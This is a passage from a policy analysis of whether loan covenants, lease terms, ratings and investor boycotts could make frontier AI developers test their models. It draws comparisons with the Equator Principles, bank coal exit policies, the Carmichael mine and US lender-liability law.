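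If the borrower does not fix the problem in time, the lenders can cancel the rest of the loan, demand their money back and take the chips, provided a required share of them ask for this. The same share can also waive a condition. Lenders could therefore negotiate a strict safety condition and excuse the borrower from it a month later, perhaps for a fee, and nobody outside the deal would have a contractual right to object.

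### The pass-through problem

All these clauses bind the SPV, which is the borrower. To bind the developer, a safety promise must also appear in every lease and compute contract in the chain between the SPV and the developer. If one contract lacks it, the lenders can only penalise the SPV for something it has no right to control.

CoreWeave's loan contains a weak version of such a clause. The SPV must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get its tenants and other occupants to follow environmental law. If a tenant refused, the SPV could argue that it had made the effort. A safety condition would need firmer wording, such as a ban on renting the chips to any developer that had not signed the promise.

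Timing is a further obstacle. CoreWeave had to give its lenders signed copies of both customer contracts before the loan took effect, because the lenders rely on those contracts for repayment. By the time lenders see a deal, the customer has usually agreed its terms and has little reason to reopen them. Lenders would need to announce a safety requirement well in advance so that companies like CoreWeave put it in their standard contracts, which one bank could hardly achieve alone.

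The promise must also remain in the contract when it is amended. Lenders to a data centre's parent company often have the right to approve important changes to project contracts, according to Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025). CoreWeave's lenders have this right only over changes that would have a Material Adverse Effect. Deleting a safety clause probably would not, so the loan would have to name the clause and forbid its removal.

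Lenders could avoid part of this chain by signing a direct agreement with Anthropic. The LMA says that lenders who take chips as collateral may require such agreements with important customers, along with step-in rights, which let the lenders take over the borrower's place in a contract if the borrower fails. Lenders use these agreements to keep the rent coming in. If Anthropic agreed to include a safety promise in one, the lenders could enforce it without relying on the SPV or Fluidstack.

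Even with the right clauses, the landlord needs a remedy it is willing to use. If it ends the lease, it loses the rent that repays its loan. A better lease would let the landlord suspend the developer's use of the chips while still collecting rent. Lenders would lose nothing during the suspension. The developer would be paying for chips it couldn't use, which would make the term effective but also lead the developer to resist it strongly.

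### A sample condition

A safety condition for a chip or data centre loan might read like this:

A lender could make independent safety reports a condition of a data centre loan. Any company that trains a frontier model on the equipment it finances would have to give the lenders a report from an independent assessor before each release of money, and every six months until the borrower has repaid the debt. The report would have to confirm that the company tested each new frontier model before releasing it and applied the safeguards that its own published safety policy requires. If a report was missing or found a failure, the lenders could hold back new money until the company corrected it. After 90 days they could also raise the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points, and the borrower could add the cost to the rent. The lenders could not demand early repayment for a safety failure alone,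 but they could do so if the company knowingly gave them a false report. The borrower would have to put these duties in its lease, and its tenant would have to put them in any contract that lets another company use the equipment. Nobody could remove them without the lenders' consent.

A full contract would define a frontier model, probably by the amount of computing used to train it, and specify who chooses the assessor. The draft relies on the developer's own policy so that bankers don't have to decide which dangers matter. But a developer could then pass by writing an undemanding policy, and a careful developer could fail by setting itself a high standard.

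If Alphabet pays for a data centre with its own cash and Google DeepMind trains a model there, there is no loan to attach a safety condition to. Alphabet's general bonds wouldn't help either, because they aren't tied to a particular site. The condition fits better where an SPV owns the building, as at Hyperion. If Meta trained models there, it would be both the tenant and the model developer, so one lease could contain the whole promise and Meta would have the power to keep it. But lenders want to take part because of Meta, so it could refuse the condition and look for other lenders, or use more of its own cash.

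**A developer renting from a specialist cloud.** CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan for equipment to serve OpenAI under a long-term agreement. Lenders have more bargaining power here because CoreWeave cannot buy chips on this scale without debt. The loan also serves one known developer, so it is clear whose models the report should cover. CoreWeave would probably accept the condition if every lender insisted on it, but it would then have to persuade OpenAI, which could threaten to rent elsewhere.

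The words "on this equipment" create a loophole in this case. Anthropic has also secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, compared with a little over 1 gigawatt in the first Broadcom chip deal. Anthropic could train its models on Amazon's chips, run the finished models on the Broadcom chips and owe the lenders no reports. Extending the condition to every frontier model the tenant trains anywhere would close the loophole, but it would let lenders who finance a small part of a developer's compute supervise all of its work, and the developer would have good reason to choose a less intrusive landlord.

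**A site shared by many tenants.** In August 2026 CoreWeave closed another loan, this one for $2.6 billion and backed by contracts with a mix of AI, financial and technology customers. The contracts average about three years and end before the loan does. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) explains that lenders had previously wanted customer contracts to last as long as the debt. Most such customers will never train a frontier model, so the definition would exempt them. CoreWeave would still need to put the clause in each new contract and have some way to notice when a tenant's training run grew large enough to meet the definition.

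The sample condition would also be unfair to the other tenants. If one developer failed its review, clause 3 would let lenders hold back money for every tenant's chips. The LMA notes that lenders to groups of data centres already face a similar choice when they decide whether a default at one site should stop draws for the others. The fair solution is to hold back only the money for the failing tenant's equipment, though this might barely affect a small tenant.

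### A higher interest rate or a delayed release?

The first Anthropic chip deal shows how strong the penalties in clause 3 would be. Suppose its lenders had agreed the condition at the start and could raise the rate by 0.25 percentage points, or 25 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). On the full $34.5 billion, the penalty would be:

$$\$34.5\text{ billion} \times 0.0025 = \$86.25\text{ million a year}$$

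Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026, so the penalty would be less than 0.2% of that. At the company's third-quarter revenue pace, it would be about 0.13%. The penalty would also be smaller at first, because the SPV pays interest only on money it has drawn. With $24 billion drawn, the penalty would be $60 million a year.

An amount this small would hardly influence when a developer released a major model. Average borrowing costs for large technology companies rose by more than five times as much in the year to October 2026, and those companies kept building. The penalty would have to be about 1.4 percentage points to cost Anthropic even 1% of its May revenue. Lenders would also have an odd incentive, since they would earn more when the developer failed to meet the safety conditions. The contract could send the extra interest to a fund for safety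 testing instead.

Lenders could also withhold one of the roughly 16 instalments in which they pay out the loan. If the instalments are equal, each is about $2.2 billion, as much as the interest penalty would total over 25 years.

| | Rate increase | One withheld release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | $86 million a year | About $2.2 billion |
| Share of $47 billion revenue | 0.18% | 4.6% |
| What the developer loses | Money | Time, until the lenders pay |
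| When lenders can use it | Until the debt is repaid | Only while money remains undrawn |

The comparison overstates the effect of withholding the release, because Anthropic would have to wait for the $2.2 billion or find it elsewhere, but would not lose it. If Anthropic could replace the money immediately at 8.5%, the rate on the deal's junior debt, instead of the 5.75% on most of the senior debt, a three-month delay would cost only about $15 million in extra interest, compared with about $22 million for the rate increase over the same period. Anthropic could also use its own $131 billion in cash, if the contracts allowed it to step in.

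A 90-day stop on lending would matter mainly when a developer cannot arrange other money in time. With sixteen releases of loan money in a little over a year, or one every three or four weeks, the stop would hold up three or four of them, worth $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion, and delay roughly a fifth to a quarter of the chips. That might matter a great deal to a developer competing to launch the next model. Broadcom, which wants to sell the racks, would press both sides to settle.

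The lenders' power would shrink each time they released part of the loan. By summer 2027 they would have about $10.5 billion left to withhold. After the last release they could only apply the small rate increase, although Anthropic would go on using the chips for years.

### Why lenders may not want the condition

Lenders want to be repaid. If they declared a default over a failed safety review, they could end up with a claim on used chips in place of a loan that was being repaid on time. And if the tenant must pay rent whether or not it uses the equipment, lenders will receive their money even when the tenant's models cause harm, as long as the tenant can still pay. From their point of view, a safety condition adds paperwork and another reason a sound loan could default.

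The sample condition addresses the fear of default by preventing lenders from demanding early repayment over a safety failure alone. They can limit their exposure by withholding new money while leaving the existing loan in place. CoreWeave's lenders already have this right when its SPV misses a financial target. They cannot seize the chips during the cure period, but they don't have to lend more.

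Cure periods suit some safety failures better than others. A developer may be able to deliver a late report or add a missing safeguard within thirty days, but it cannot undo a release. If it released a dangerous model without testing it, it could run the tests afterwards and satisfy the lenders, although users would already have had the model for weeks.

Lenders have a financial reason to care about serious accidents that could lead a government to shut down a developer's models or forbid further training. The developer might then lose the income that pays its rent, or claim that the order excused it from paying. Under CoreWeave's loan, a suspended customer contract becomes an event of default if the SPV cannot replace it within 90 days. A lender worried about this would want early warning of safety problems, which is the reason Goulston & Storrs give for their proposed covenants on AI governance.

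This self-interest covers only a small part of the danger. Suppose lenders saw a 1% chance each year of a shutdown that would cost them half their money. Their expected loss would be 0.5% a year, which they could cover by charging an extra half a percentage point. One banker told Reuters that investors are already becoming comfortable with pricing the risk that a data centre project will be cancelled. A higher rate compensates lenders but doesn't make the developer any safer. Where Broadcom covers most of the loss, lenders have even less reason to ask for safety conditions. Their calculation also leaves out harm to people who have no claim on the borrower.

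Competition between lenders makes a voluntary condition even harder to impose. In December 2025 some borrowers were asking for loans of more than 100% of a project's construction cost, and one wanted 150%, according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025). In that market, a lender that insisted on model testing would probably have lost the deal. By the autumn of 2026 lenders were in a stronger position, but they were using it to get higher interest and safer contracts for themselves.

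Private credit funds could undercut a bank that asked for safety terms, but they often borrow from banks themselves, using the loans they hold as collateral. Some big banks lend 60% to 70% of the value of those loans, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Banks Are Pulling Back* (2026). The bank decides which loans count as collateral. If it excluded data centre loans that lacked a safety condition, a fund holding $1 billion of them would have to find $600 million to $700 million elsewhere. Banks have already tightened their limits on technology loans in this way because they fear losses. They could do the same for safety, but they would need a reason to turn away business they expect to be profitable.

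## Did environmental conditions on project loans change what was built?

For more than twenty years, banks have written conditions into loans for the public's benefit. Many large lenders have promised to finance a dam, mine or pipeline only if its owner studies the harm the project might do to people and wildlife and agrees to limit it. People living near a dam usually have no claim on the borrower, and neither would most of the people a dangerous AI model might hurt. These loans are therefore some of the best evidence on what a safety condition could achieve.

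### How the conditions work

The standards come from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. The eight Performance Standards in force today, published by IFC (2012), cover risk management, working conditions, pollution, community safety, resettlement, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. IFC finances only projects that it expects to meet the standards within a reasonable time.

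Commercial banks apply the same standards through the Equator Principles, a voluntary agreement. A bank that signs must use them for project finance whenever a project costs $10 million or more, and for some large corporate loans that mainly pay for one project. Under the current text, Equator Principles (2020), a loan to a high-risk project goes through these steps:

1. The bank puts the project in category A, B or C according to the harm it could do.
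2. The borrower carries out an environmental and social impact assessment and publishes at least a summary online.
3. The borrower writes a plan for managing the harm. If the project falls short of a standard, the bank and the borrower agree an action plan to close the gap.
4. An independent consultant reviews the assessment and the plans for the bank.
5. The borrower promises in the loan contract to follow the plans and to report on them at least once a year.
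6. Independent experts monitor the project, or check the borrower's own monitoring, until the loan ends.
7. If the borrower breaks a promise, the bank first helps it to put things right. The bank can declare an event of default if the borrower is still in breach after an agreed grace period.

In May 2026 the office that runs the Principles published guidance on data centres, written by the engineering firm Arup. The Equator Principles (2026) guidance gives examples for each category, some of which appear here:

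| Category | Possible harm | A data centre that might fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Significant, and diverse, irreversible or unprecedented | A campus on undeveloped land that needs a new gas power plant |
| B | Limited, mostly reversible and mostly confined to the site | A mid-sized centre in an industrial zone, using mainly existing power and water supplies |
| C | Little or none | An upgrade inside an existing building |

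The rules are looser in rich countries. For 35 "Designated Countries", including the United States, the Equator Principles office assumes that national law already protects people and nature. A bank lending there mainly checks that the project obeys local law. Since 2020 it must also consider whether any IFC standards would be useful guidance.

Nobody outside the loan can enforce these requirements, and the Principles give local people no legal rights against a bank. Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* says the central office has the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* says the office does not verify what banks report. Each full member must arrange an independent review of a sample of its deals every three years.

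### Why banks signed, and why some left

Ten banks launched the Principles in Washington on 4 June 2003, according to *Banking on Sustainability?*, a history of the agreement. Campaign groups had been criticizing banks for financing industrial projects that damaged communities in developing countries. In *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights*, Wright (2011) traces the agreement between these "fiercely competitive" banks to that criticism.

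A shared standard also made a bank less likely to lose a deal by demanding an impact assessment, because the borrower gained less by switching to a rival that demanded one too. Large projects usually borrow from several banks, so a bank that wanted to sell part of a loan to a signatory also had a reason to follow the standard. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (2019) studies adoption as a choice that banks may copy from the banks they lend with.

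Signing the Equator Principles did not appear to cost banks much. *Banking on the Equator* (2007) found that shareholders did not react badly when banks announced they had signed. It also found that signatories were much larger than other banks and had different social and environmental policies, and it concluded that they signed to signal responsible conduct.

Membership of the Equator Principles grew from ten to 83 by the end of 2015, according to *The Equator Principles*, a paper for a United Nations inquiry. The campaign group BankTrack reports in *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) that membership later reached 138, then fell to 126 by June 2026. Many of the departing members were American. JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all left by March 2024, according to Jessop, Binnie and Kerber's *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*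 (2024). Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organisation, and JPMorgan said its own staff and procedures made membership unnecessary. Republican politicians had also been suggesting that banks in such groups might be breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to act together against a customer.

All four banks said the Principles would still inform their decisions, but they no longer have to report each year on the projects they finance this way or undergo the review every three years. All except Wells Fargo have also arranged debt for AI computing.

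The remaining members of the Equator Principles have become careful about antitrust law. Each must decide on its own how to treat a project, and the Equator Principles office forbids them to propose a "collective boycott" of any client or industry. Banks could therefore adopt the same AI safety checklist, but they may face legal action if they agree to refuse the same developer.

The agreement has continued despite the departures. Germany's Commerzbank joined in 2025 and Sweden's export credit agency in September 2026, as the Equator Principles (2026) office announced.

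### Did the Principles improve projects?

There is much better evidence on which banks signed the Equator Principles than on what happened at the projects they financed. A good test would compare similar projects with and without an Equator lender, but it would be hard to run because the signatories were already larger than other banks and had different policies. If their projects did less damage, the reason might be the kind of bank that signs or the kind of client it attracts.

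IFC estimates in *ESG Policies and Standards* that $4.5 trillion of investment in emerging markets over a decade followed its standards or others inspired by them. This figure shows how far the standards have spread, but not how many of those projects would have been built differently without them.

BankTrack looked for signs of compliance in 37 Equator projects in industries such as oil, mining and hydropower. The borrower should have consulted local people and given them a way to complain. In 24 projects, BankTrack could not find evidence of at least one of these, and in 16 of those 24 it found evidence of neither. BankTrack campaigns against many such projects and chose risky industries. A borrower may also consult people without leaving a public record, but local people ought to be able to find a complaints procedure meant for them.

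So the Principles probably led to many assessments and some better plans. It is much less clear that they stopped harmful projects, and the best-known test of their ability to do so went badly.

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois. It cost $3.8 billion, and the companies behind it arranged a $2.5 billion loan, according to Common Dreams (2016). Euromoney's *Between Standing Rock and a hard place* reports that 13 of the 17 banks involved had signed the Principles. The route crossed land sacred to Indigenous people and threatened drinking water, and thousands of people came to protest. In November 2016, 26 environmental groups called on the banks to stop funding the pipeline.

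Euromoney judged that the loan violated the Principles. *Raising the bar* (2018), by the investment manager Hermes, reports that the banks claimed to have followed them. The rules for rich countries could support either view. A bank could treat US permits and consultation as sufficient, even though the protesters' complaint was that the US process had failed them.

Some banks withdrew after the outcry, as Mapalo notes in a New York University law journal. The loan had already been signed by then, and when a bank sells its share of a signed loan, it ends its own involvement but the borrower keeps the money. BankTrack's *Ten Equator banks demand decisive action on Indigenous peoples following DAPL debacle* (2017) made public a letter in which ten signatory banks from four European countries asked for changes to the Equator Principles, but the pipeline was already carrying oil by that time.

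The 2020 text closed part of the gap. An independent consultant must now evaluate the consultation when a project affects Indigenous land in certain ways, even in a rich country. But if it remains unclear whether the community consented, the bank decides whether to accept this as a "justified deviation" from the standard. The Principles still do not rule out new fossil fuel projects, although BankTrack had campaigned for a complete ban.

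A loan condition that only required an AI developer to obey US law would have the same weakness, because the lender could not use it against dangers the law doesn't cover.

### When banks refused coal

Some banks went further and stopped financing coal. A coal exit policy is a bank's public promise to end or restrict business with companies that mine or burn coal. The usual objection is that another lender will take the bank's place.

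Harvard Business School economists Green and Vallee tested that objection in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024). They measured how strict the policies were and whether banks kept to them, then compared coal companies that were more and less exposed to banks with such policies. The more exposed companies got less financing and mostly failed to replace it from other sources, and their power plants were more likely to close.

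The January 2024 draft of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions. The published version lowers the estimate to 0.62 gigatons. This is roughly what the world's energy use emits in six days, but it is large for something banks did voluntarily.

A comparison like this can mislead if banks with strict policies lent mainly in countries that were closing coal plants anyway. Still, an effect on closures is more than most theories of finance would predict. Green and Vallee explain that refusing to lend can work if enough banks do it, or if borrowers have trouble switching lenders.

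Both conditions may have been missing in an earlier case. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied bank policies against mountaintop removal, a form of coal mining that blasts away the tops of mountains. Because banks introduced these policies at different times, the researchers could compare companies before and after. They found no meaningful changes. One likely reason is that the policies covered only one mining method and left many other lenders available, whereas exit policies eventually covered much of the coal industry.

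Coal was also an unusually easy industry for banks to leave. It faced competition from gas and renewable power, so a bank that stopped lending to it gave up relatively little future business. AI companies are growing quickly and borrowing more each year, so a bank that refused to lend to them would give up much more.

A coal policy is also simple to apply, because the bank only has to check whether a client mines or burns coal, not how carefully it does so. The AI equivalent would be refusing to finance anyone who trains a frontier model, however safely. A policy that distinguished careful developers from careless ones would need the inspections that coal policies avoid.

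Coal plants can run for decades and may need new loans along the way, which helps explain why some operating plants closed when lenders refused them. Anthropic's first chip deal gives lenders fewer chances to refuse, since the chips may be nearly obsolete by the time the lease ends.

### Carmichael, the mine that shrank

The Indian company Adani planned to dig up 60 million tonnes of coal a year at Carmichael, in Queensland, Australia, at a cost of A$16.5 billion. More than 30 banks and other lenders did not finance it, according to The Conversation's *Adani's new mini version of its mega mine*. SBS reported that Australia's four biggest banks refused. Insurers also turned the project down.

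Adani missed a March 2018 deadline to raise its first $3 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *India's Adani to fully fund scaled-down Carmichael mine*. The Queensland government had already vetoed about A$900 million of federal money for a railway to the mine. In late 2018 Adani announced that it would pay for a smaller mine itself.

| | Original plan | Self-funded plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | A$16.5 billion | A$2 billion |
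| Coal per year | 60 million tonnes | 15 million tonnes, rising to 27.5 million |

The refusals probably reduced the amount of coal that Adani could mine, at least for some years, but they weren't the only cause. The project also faced lawsuits and an environmental campaign that Environmental Law Australia's *Carmichael coal mine case* calls the country's biggest since the 1980s. The state's veto also removed money that no private bank controlled.

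Adani found a cheaper design, which cut its budget by 88% but its planned output by only 54% to 75%. The head of its mining business said that decisions about the mine and the railway had made the project much simpler to finance. A company that has to use its own money has a strong reason to look for such a design.

The smaller mine may also make it easier for other mines to open. Tim Buckley, a prominent critic of the project, told Fortune (2018) that even a mine producing 10 million tonnes a year could open up the region to as much as 300 million. Another analyst in the article expected lenders to be just as reluctant to fund the region's other projects, and added that mining companies with enough money often pay for projects themselves.

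Anthropic has enough cash to fund a smaller project itself, as Adani did, but a cut in size would reduce the danger less than it did for Adani's mine. A mine a quarter of the size produces about a quarter of the coal each year, while a developer with a quarter of the chips can still train a dangerous model by running them for longer. Lenders might delay the model by refusing, but its effects could be much the same once it was trained.

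### When the law made a lender pay

All these conditions were voluntary. For a few years in the 1990s, American lenders faced the possibility of paying for a borrower's pollution themselves.

A 1980 US law, often called Superfund, makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up. Congress exempted lenders who held a property only as collateral and took no part in managing it. Fleet Factors lent to Swainsboro Print Works, a Georgia cloth printer that went bankrupt. Fleet seized the company's stock and equipment, had a liquidator sell much of it, and hired a salvage firm to remove the rest. More than 700 drums said to contain toxic chemicals were left behind, along with 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos, according to Mondaq's *Managing Lender Liability*. The Environmental Protection Agency spent nearly half a million dollars on the site and sued Fleet to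 recover the money.

In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a lender could be liable if it had the capacity to influence how a borrower handled its waste, even if it had not used that power. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993) records that a trial court held the lender, Fleet Factors, liable in 1993 for what its agents had done at the site. That was a much narrower reason, but for the previous three years any lender with a say in a borrower's affairs had cause to worry.

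In response, banks increasingly had experts check a site and its history for pollution before accepting the land as collateral, even if the borrower was financially healthy. They did not need a campaign or shared principles to persuade them.

The ruling also discouraged lenders from getting involved in how borrowers handled waste, because more power over the waste meant more risk for the lender. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Fleet Factors predicted that lenders would stop helping troubled borrowers and that more of those borrowers would go bankrupt, according to Mondaq. A safety condition gives a lender the same kind of influence over an AI developer, so under a rule like the one from 1990, a bank's lawyers would tell it to leave the condition out.

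The Environmental Protection Agency's 1992 rule to protect lenders failed. Congress changed the law on 30 September 1996, as WilmerHale's *Limits on Lender and Fiduciary Liability* explains. Under the new law, a lender counts as taking part in management only if it actually does so. It can write environmental promises into a loan, inspect the site and enforce the promises without becoming liable for the clean-up. Banks still had a reason to inspect, because polluted land is poor collateral.

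Legislators could use the same combination for AI by making lenders liable for certain harms from models trained on equipment they finance, and exempting any lender that required an independent safety report. The exemption would have to protect lenders who use their influence over borrowers, which the 1990 ruling did not do.

This would be harder for AI than it was for land, because experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, whereas an inspector can have soil tested in a laboratory. The liability could also be much larger. A bank can absorb a clean-up bill of half a million dollars, but if it faced liability for a disaster costing hundreds of billions, it would probably stop lending to the industry or lend through a company with too little money to be worth suing.

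### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Equator Principles guidance on data centres covers electricity, water, waste, noise, land and supply chains. It mentions AI mainly as a reason data centres need so much power, and does not list the dangers of the models themselves among the risks. It mentions privacy and freedom of expression, but notes that operators usually don't control what customers do with their computers. It leaves each bank to judge a data centre's purpose under its own policies.

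Its treatment of electricity shows how a condition on a landlord's loan can miss what the tenant does. Borrowers must count emissions from the fuel they burn and the electricity they buy. If a developer builds an empty shell and the tenant runs the computers, the tenant's electricity can fall into a third class of emissions, which the borrower need not count. Yet electricity can account for up to 80% of a data centre's lifetime emissions, before any allowance for renewable power. A lender can therefore follow the rules and still leave out most of the emissions.

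In its guidance, Arup gives a one-gigawatt campus of this type as an example of a category A project and advises the banks to check the lease for performance targets, reporting duties and rights to audit the tenant. A safety condition would need the same clauses. But Arup also notes that hyperscale tenants impose strict environmental requirements on the companies that build for them. Few landlords would be determined enough to impose a requirement on such a tenant.

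Pollution and model risk also differ in ways that no lease can fix:

| | Harm from a mine, dam or pipeline | Danger from a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it happens | Mostly near the site | Wherever people use or copy the model |
| What causes it | The asset that the loan pays for | A model that its developer can move to other chips |
| What a lender can measure it against | IFC standards and environmental law | Mostly developers' own policies, and some recent laws |
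| When experts can assess it | Largely before construction | Largely after training |
| Who can complain | Neighbours the borrower can identify | Often nobody in particular until harm occurs |

Some risks from AI models are tied to a particular site. A thief might steal a model from the data centre that holds it, so lenders could make good security a condition of the loan and send someone to check the locks and the network. This would resemble an ordinary environmental condition much more than a promise to test models for dangerous abilities would.

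Some environmental harm is global too, such as the warming caused by carbon dioxide. Equator banks require borrowers to study cleaner alternatives and publish their emissions if a project will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A threshold for training compute would be a cruder measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what they can do and in how well their developers control them.

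The category A definition would fit a frontier model quite well, since the harm could be irreversible and unprecedented. A bank that took the wording literally could class a training site as high risk today. It would then look for a standard for the developer to meet, but none of IFC's eight covers the testing of AI models.

Even then, the Principles would probably leave out many of the loans that finance frontier AI. They cover five financial products, nearly all connected with building or buying a project. A loan secured on racks of chips looks more like asset finance as the Principles define it, which is not one of the five. The Principles don't cover corporate bonds either, and a private credit fund that never signed them has no duty to apply them.

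IFC says it is revising its standards and expects to open a public consultation in January 2027. Someone could propose a ninth standard, on AI. Equator banks would have to apply it to a data centre in India or Brazil, but for one in Texas they would only have to consider using it as guidance.

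## Could bond investors make unsafe AI development more expensive?

Corporate bonds fall outside the Equator Principles, but an investor who buys one from Alphabet is lending to Google DeepMind's parent company. Alphabet could therefore make a promise about model testing directly to bondholders, whereas with a loan to an SPV the promise would have to go through a landlord and a lease. However, bondholders have much less say over a borrower than project lenders do.

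### What a bondholder controls

Unlike project lenders, bond investors pay the whole sum on the day of the sale, usually for general purposes, so they have no later payment to withhold. Bond covenants also contain few restrictions. A highly rated company typically promises not to pledge its best assets to other lenders and to follow certain rules if it merges, but it makes no promise about the safety of its products.

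A bond may have thousands of holders, who rely on a trustee, usually a bank, to act for them. Before a default, US law requires the trustee to do little beyond the tasks listed in the bond contract. After a default, the trustee must act as a careful person would in their own affairs, and holders of a quarter of the bonds can usually demand early repayment. If Alphabet released a dangerous model and kept paying interest, it would have broken no promise to its bondholders, and the trustee would have no reason to act.

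As with the Dakota Access loan, an investor who sells a company's bonds takes no money away from the company. Investors can next refuse to lend when the company sells a new bond or has to replace an old one. That can be a long wait, because hyperscalers now commonly borrow for 20 or 30 years, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

Investors therefore have most of their influence just before a bond sale, and they were using it in 2026. Brill (2026) writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that they wanted faster repayment, finished buildings, stronger leases and more collateral. Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold this debt. All four demands protect repayment rather than AI safety, but they show that buyers can change the terms of a deal when a borrower needs their money.

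Borrowers may not need bond investors this much for long. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, so their borrowing could start to fall in 2028. Investors who wanted a safety term would have the most bargaining power in the next two years or so.

### Do credit ratings count AI safety?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many life insurers and pension funds buy little debt below investment grade, so a single agency's decision can add or remove a large group of buyers.

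In June 2026 the agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. The rating applied to the junior part of Anthropic's first chip financing, which Broadcom does not support. According to a Financial Times account relayed by 许 in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income and a forecast for the next quarter, but not its free cash flow. KBRA's analysts filled the gaps with assumptions and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. The account mentions no safety information, and since KBRA didn't get free cash flow, it probably didn't get safety test results either.

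The larger agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, matter more. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers for both developers were pressing for them to receive investment-grade ratings soon after listing. By late October, Blackstone was telling investors that Anthropic might fall short of investment grade, according to EconoTimes (2026). Anthropic has since listed, and *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) attributes the continuing doubts about its rating to the company's infrastructure commitments.

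All three agencies consider social and governance risks when those risks could affect repayment. None appears to have made frontier model safety a separate rating factor in 2025 or 2026. A dangerous release could still lower a developer's rating if it led to lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop sales. But a careless developer with steady income could easily get a better rating than a careful one that was short of cash.

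Bond investors seem to demand higher yields from companies whose industry governments might restrict. *Too-big-to-strand?* compares fossil fuel companies by how much of their reserves lie in countries with strict climate policies. A one-standard-deviation rise in this exposure raised a company's bond spread, the extra yield it pays over government debt, by about 6%, or about 5 basis points on a spread of 80. Loans made jointly by groups of banks showed little such effect, which suggests that a company facing higher bond yields could borrow from banks instead.

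### The arithmetic of a boycott

Investors could also refuse to hold the securities of developers they consider unsafe. Other investors would then buy those securities only at a lower price, which would increase the developers' cost of capital (the return they must offer to raise money). Some projects would no longer be worth building.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect should be for shares. Berk and van Binsbergen start from a standard model in which all investors weigh expected return against risk. Some of them then refuse to hold the shares of harmful companies. The excluded companies' cost of capital rises, relative to that of other companies, by approximately:

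$$\Delta \approx M \times V \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (1-\rho^2)$$

- $\Delta$ is the extra annual return that the excluded companies must offer.
- $M$ is the market risk premium, the extra annual return that investors expect from shares over safe government debt.
- $V$ is the excluded companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the share of all investors' wealth that belongs to the boycotters.
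- $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between the excluded shares and the rest of the market, which is 1 if they always move together.

The fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the boycotters' wealth divided by everyone else's, since everyone else has to hold the shares the boycotters won't. The last term measures how poorly other shares substitute for the excluded ones. If the two groups of shares rise and fall almost together, a small discount is enough to persuade investors to hold more of the excluded ones.

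For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen used a risk premium of 6%, an excluded share of 27%, boycotters with 2% of the wealth and a correlation of 0.93:

$$0.06 \times 0.27 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times (1-0.93^2) \approx 0.000045$$

That is a little under half a basis point, or about $45,000 a year on $1 billion. If the boycotters held a third of all wealth, the effect would still be only about 11 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that a boycott would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also studied companies that joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible shares. Share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

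A boycott of AI companies would probably have a somewhat larger effect, because the industry makes up so much of the market and its shares can move independently of other shares. If investors with 10% of all wealth refused to hold AI companies worth 30% of the market, and the correlation was 0.8, the formula gives 7.2 basis points. The complete version also multiplies by the ratio of the excluded shares' variance (a measure of how widely their returns swing) to the market's, which Berk and van Binsbergen could treat as one. If AI shares had twice the market's variance, the figure would be about 14 basis points. A boycott aimed only at careless developers would target a much smaller $V$, which would usually make the penalty smaller too.

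The formula does not transfer directly to bonds. A highly rated bond carries much less risk than a share, so its buyers earn a much smaller premium than 6%, and a boycott has less of a premium to increase. Bonds from healthy companies also tend to be close substitutes, because most of them pay on time. Both differences make a bond boycott look weaker than a share boycott. On the other hand, a hyperscaler that is building data centres has to keep returning to the bond market, while a company can go years without selling a share.

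### When buyers run short

The formula also assumes that the remaining investors will always buy more of an unpopular security if its price falls slightly. But many bond funds limit how much they may hold from one company or industry, so a fund that has reached its limit for Alphabet can't buy more even at a lower price. If other buyers then refuse Alphabet's bonds, the company has to find new buyers, who may want a much larger discount.

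Something like this happened in 2026 without a boycott. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) describes fund managers who did not expect hyperscalers to default but were being offered too many of their bonds, so they asked for more yield and reconsidered their limits. Alphabet had to offer a large discount to complete a sale in August, while other corporate bonds attracted strong demand at spreads near historic lows. A fund manager at Capital Group told Chief Investment Officer that some new bonds from companies rated A or AA were trading like bonds rated BBB or even BB. Investors evidently did not treat AI bonds and other corporate bonds as near-perfect substitutes, so the formula probably understates what a boycott could do in such a market.

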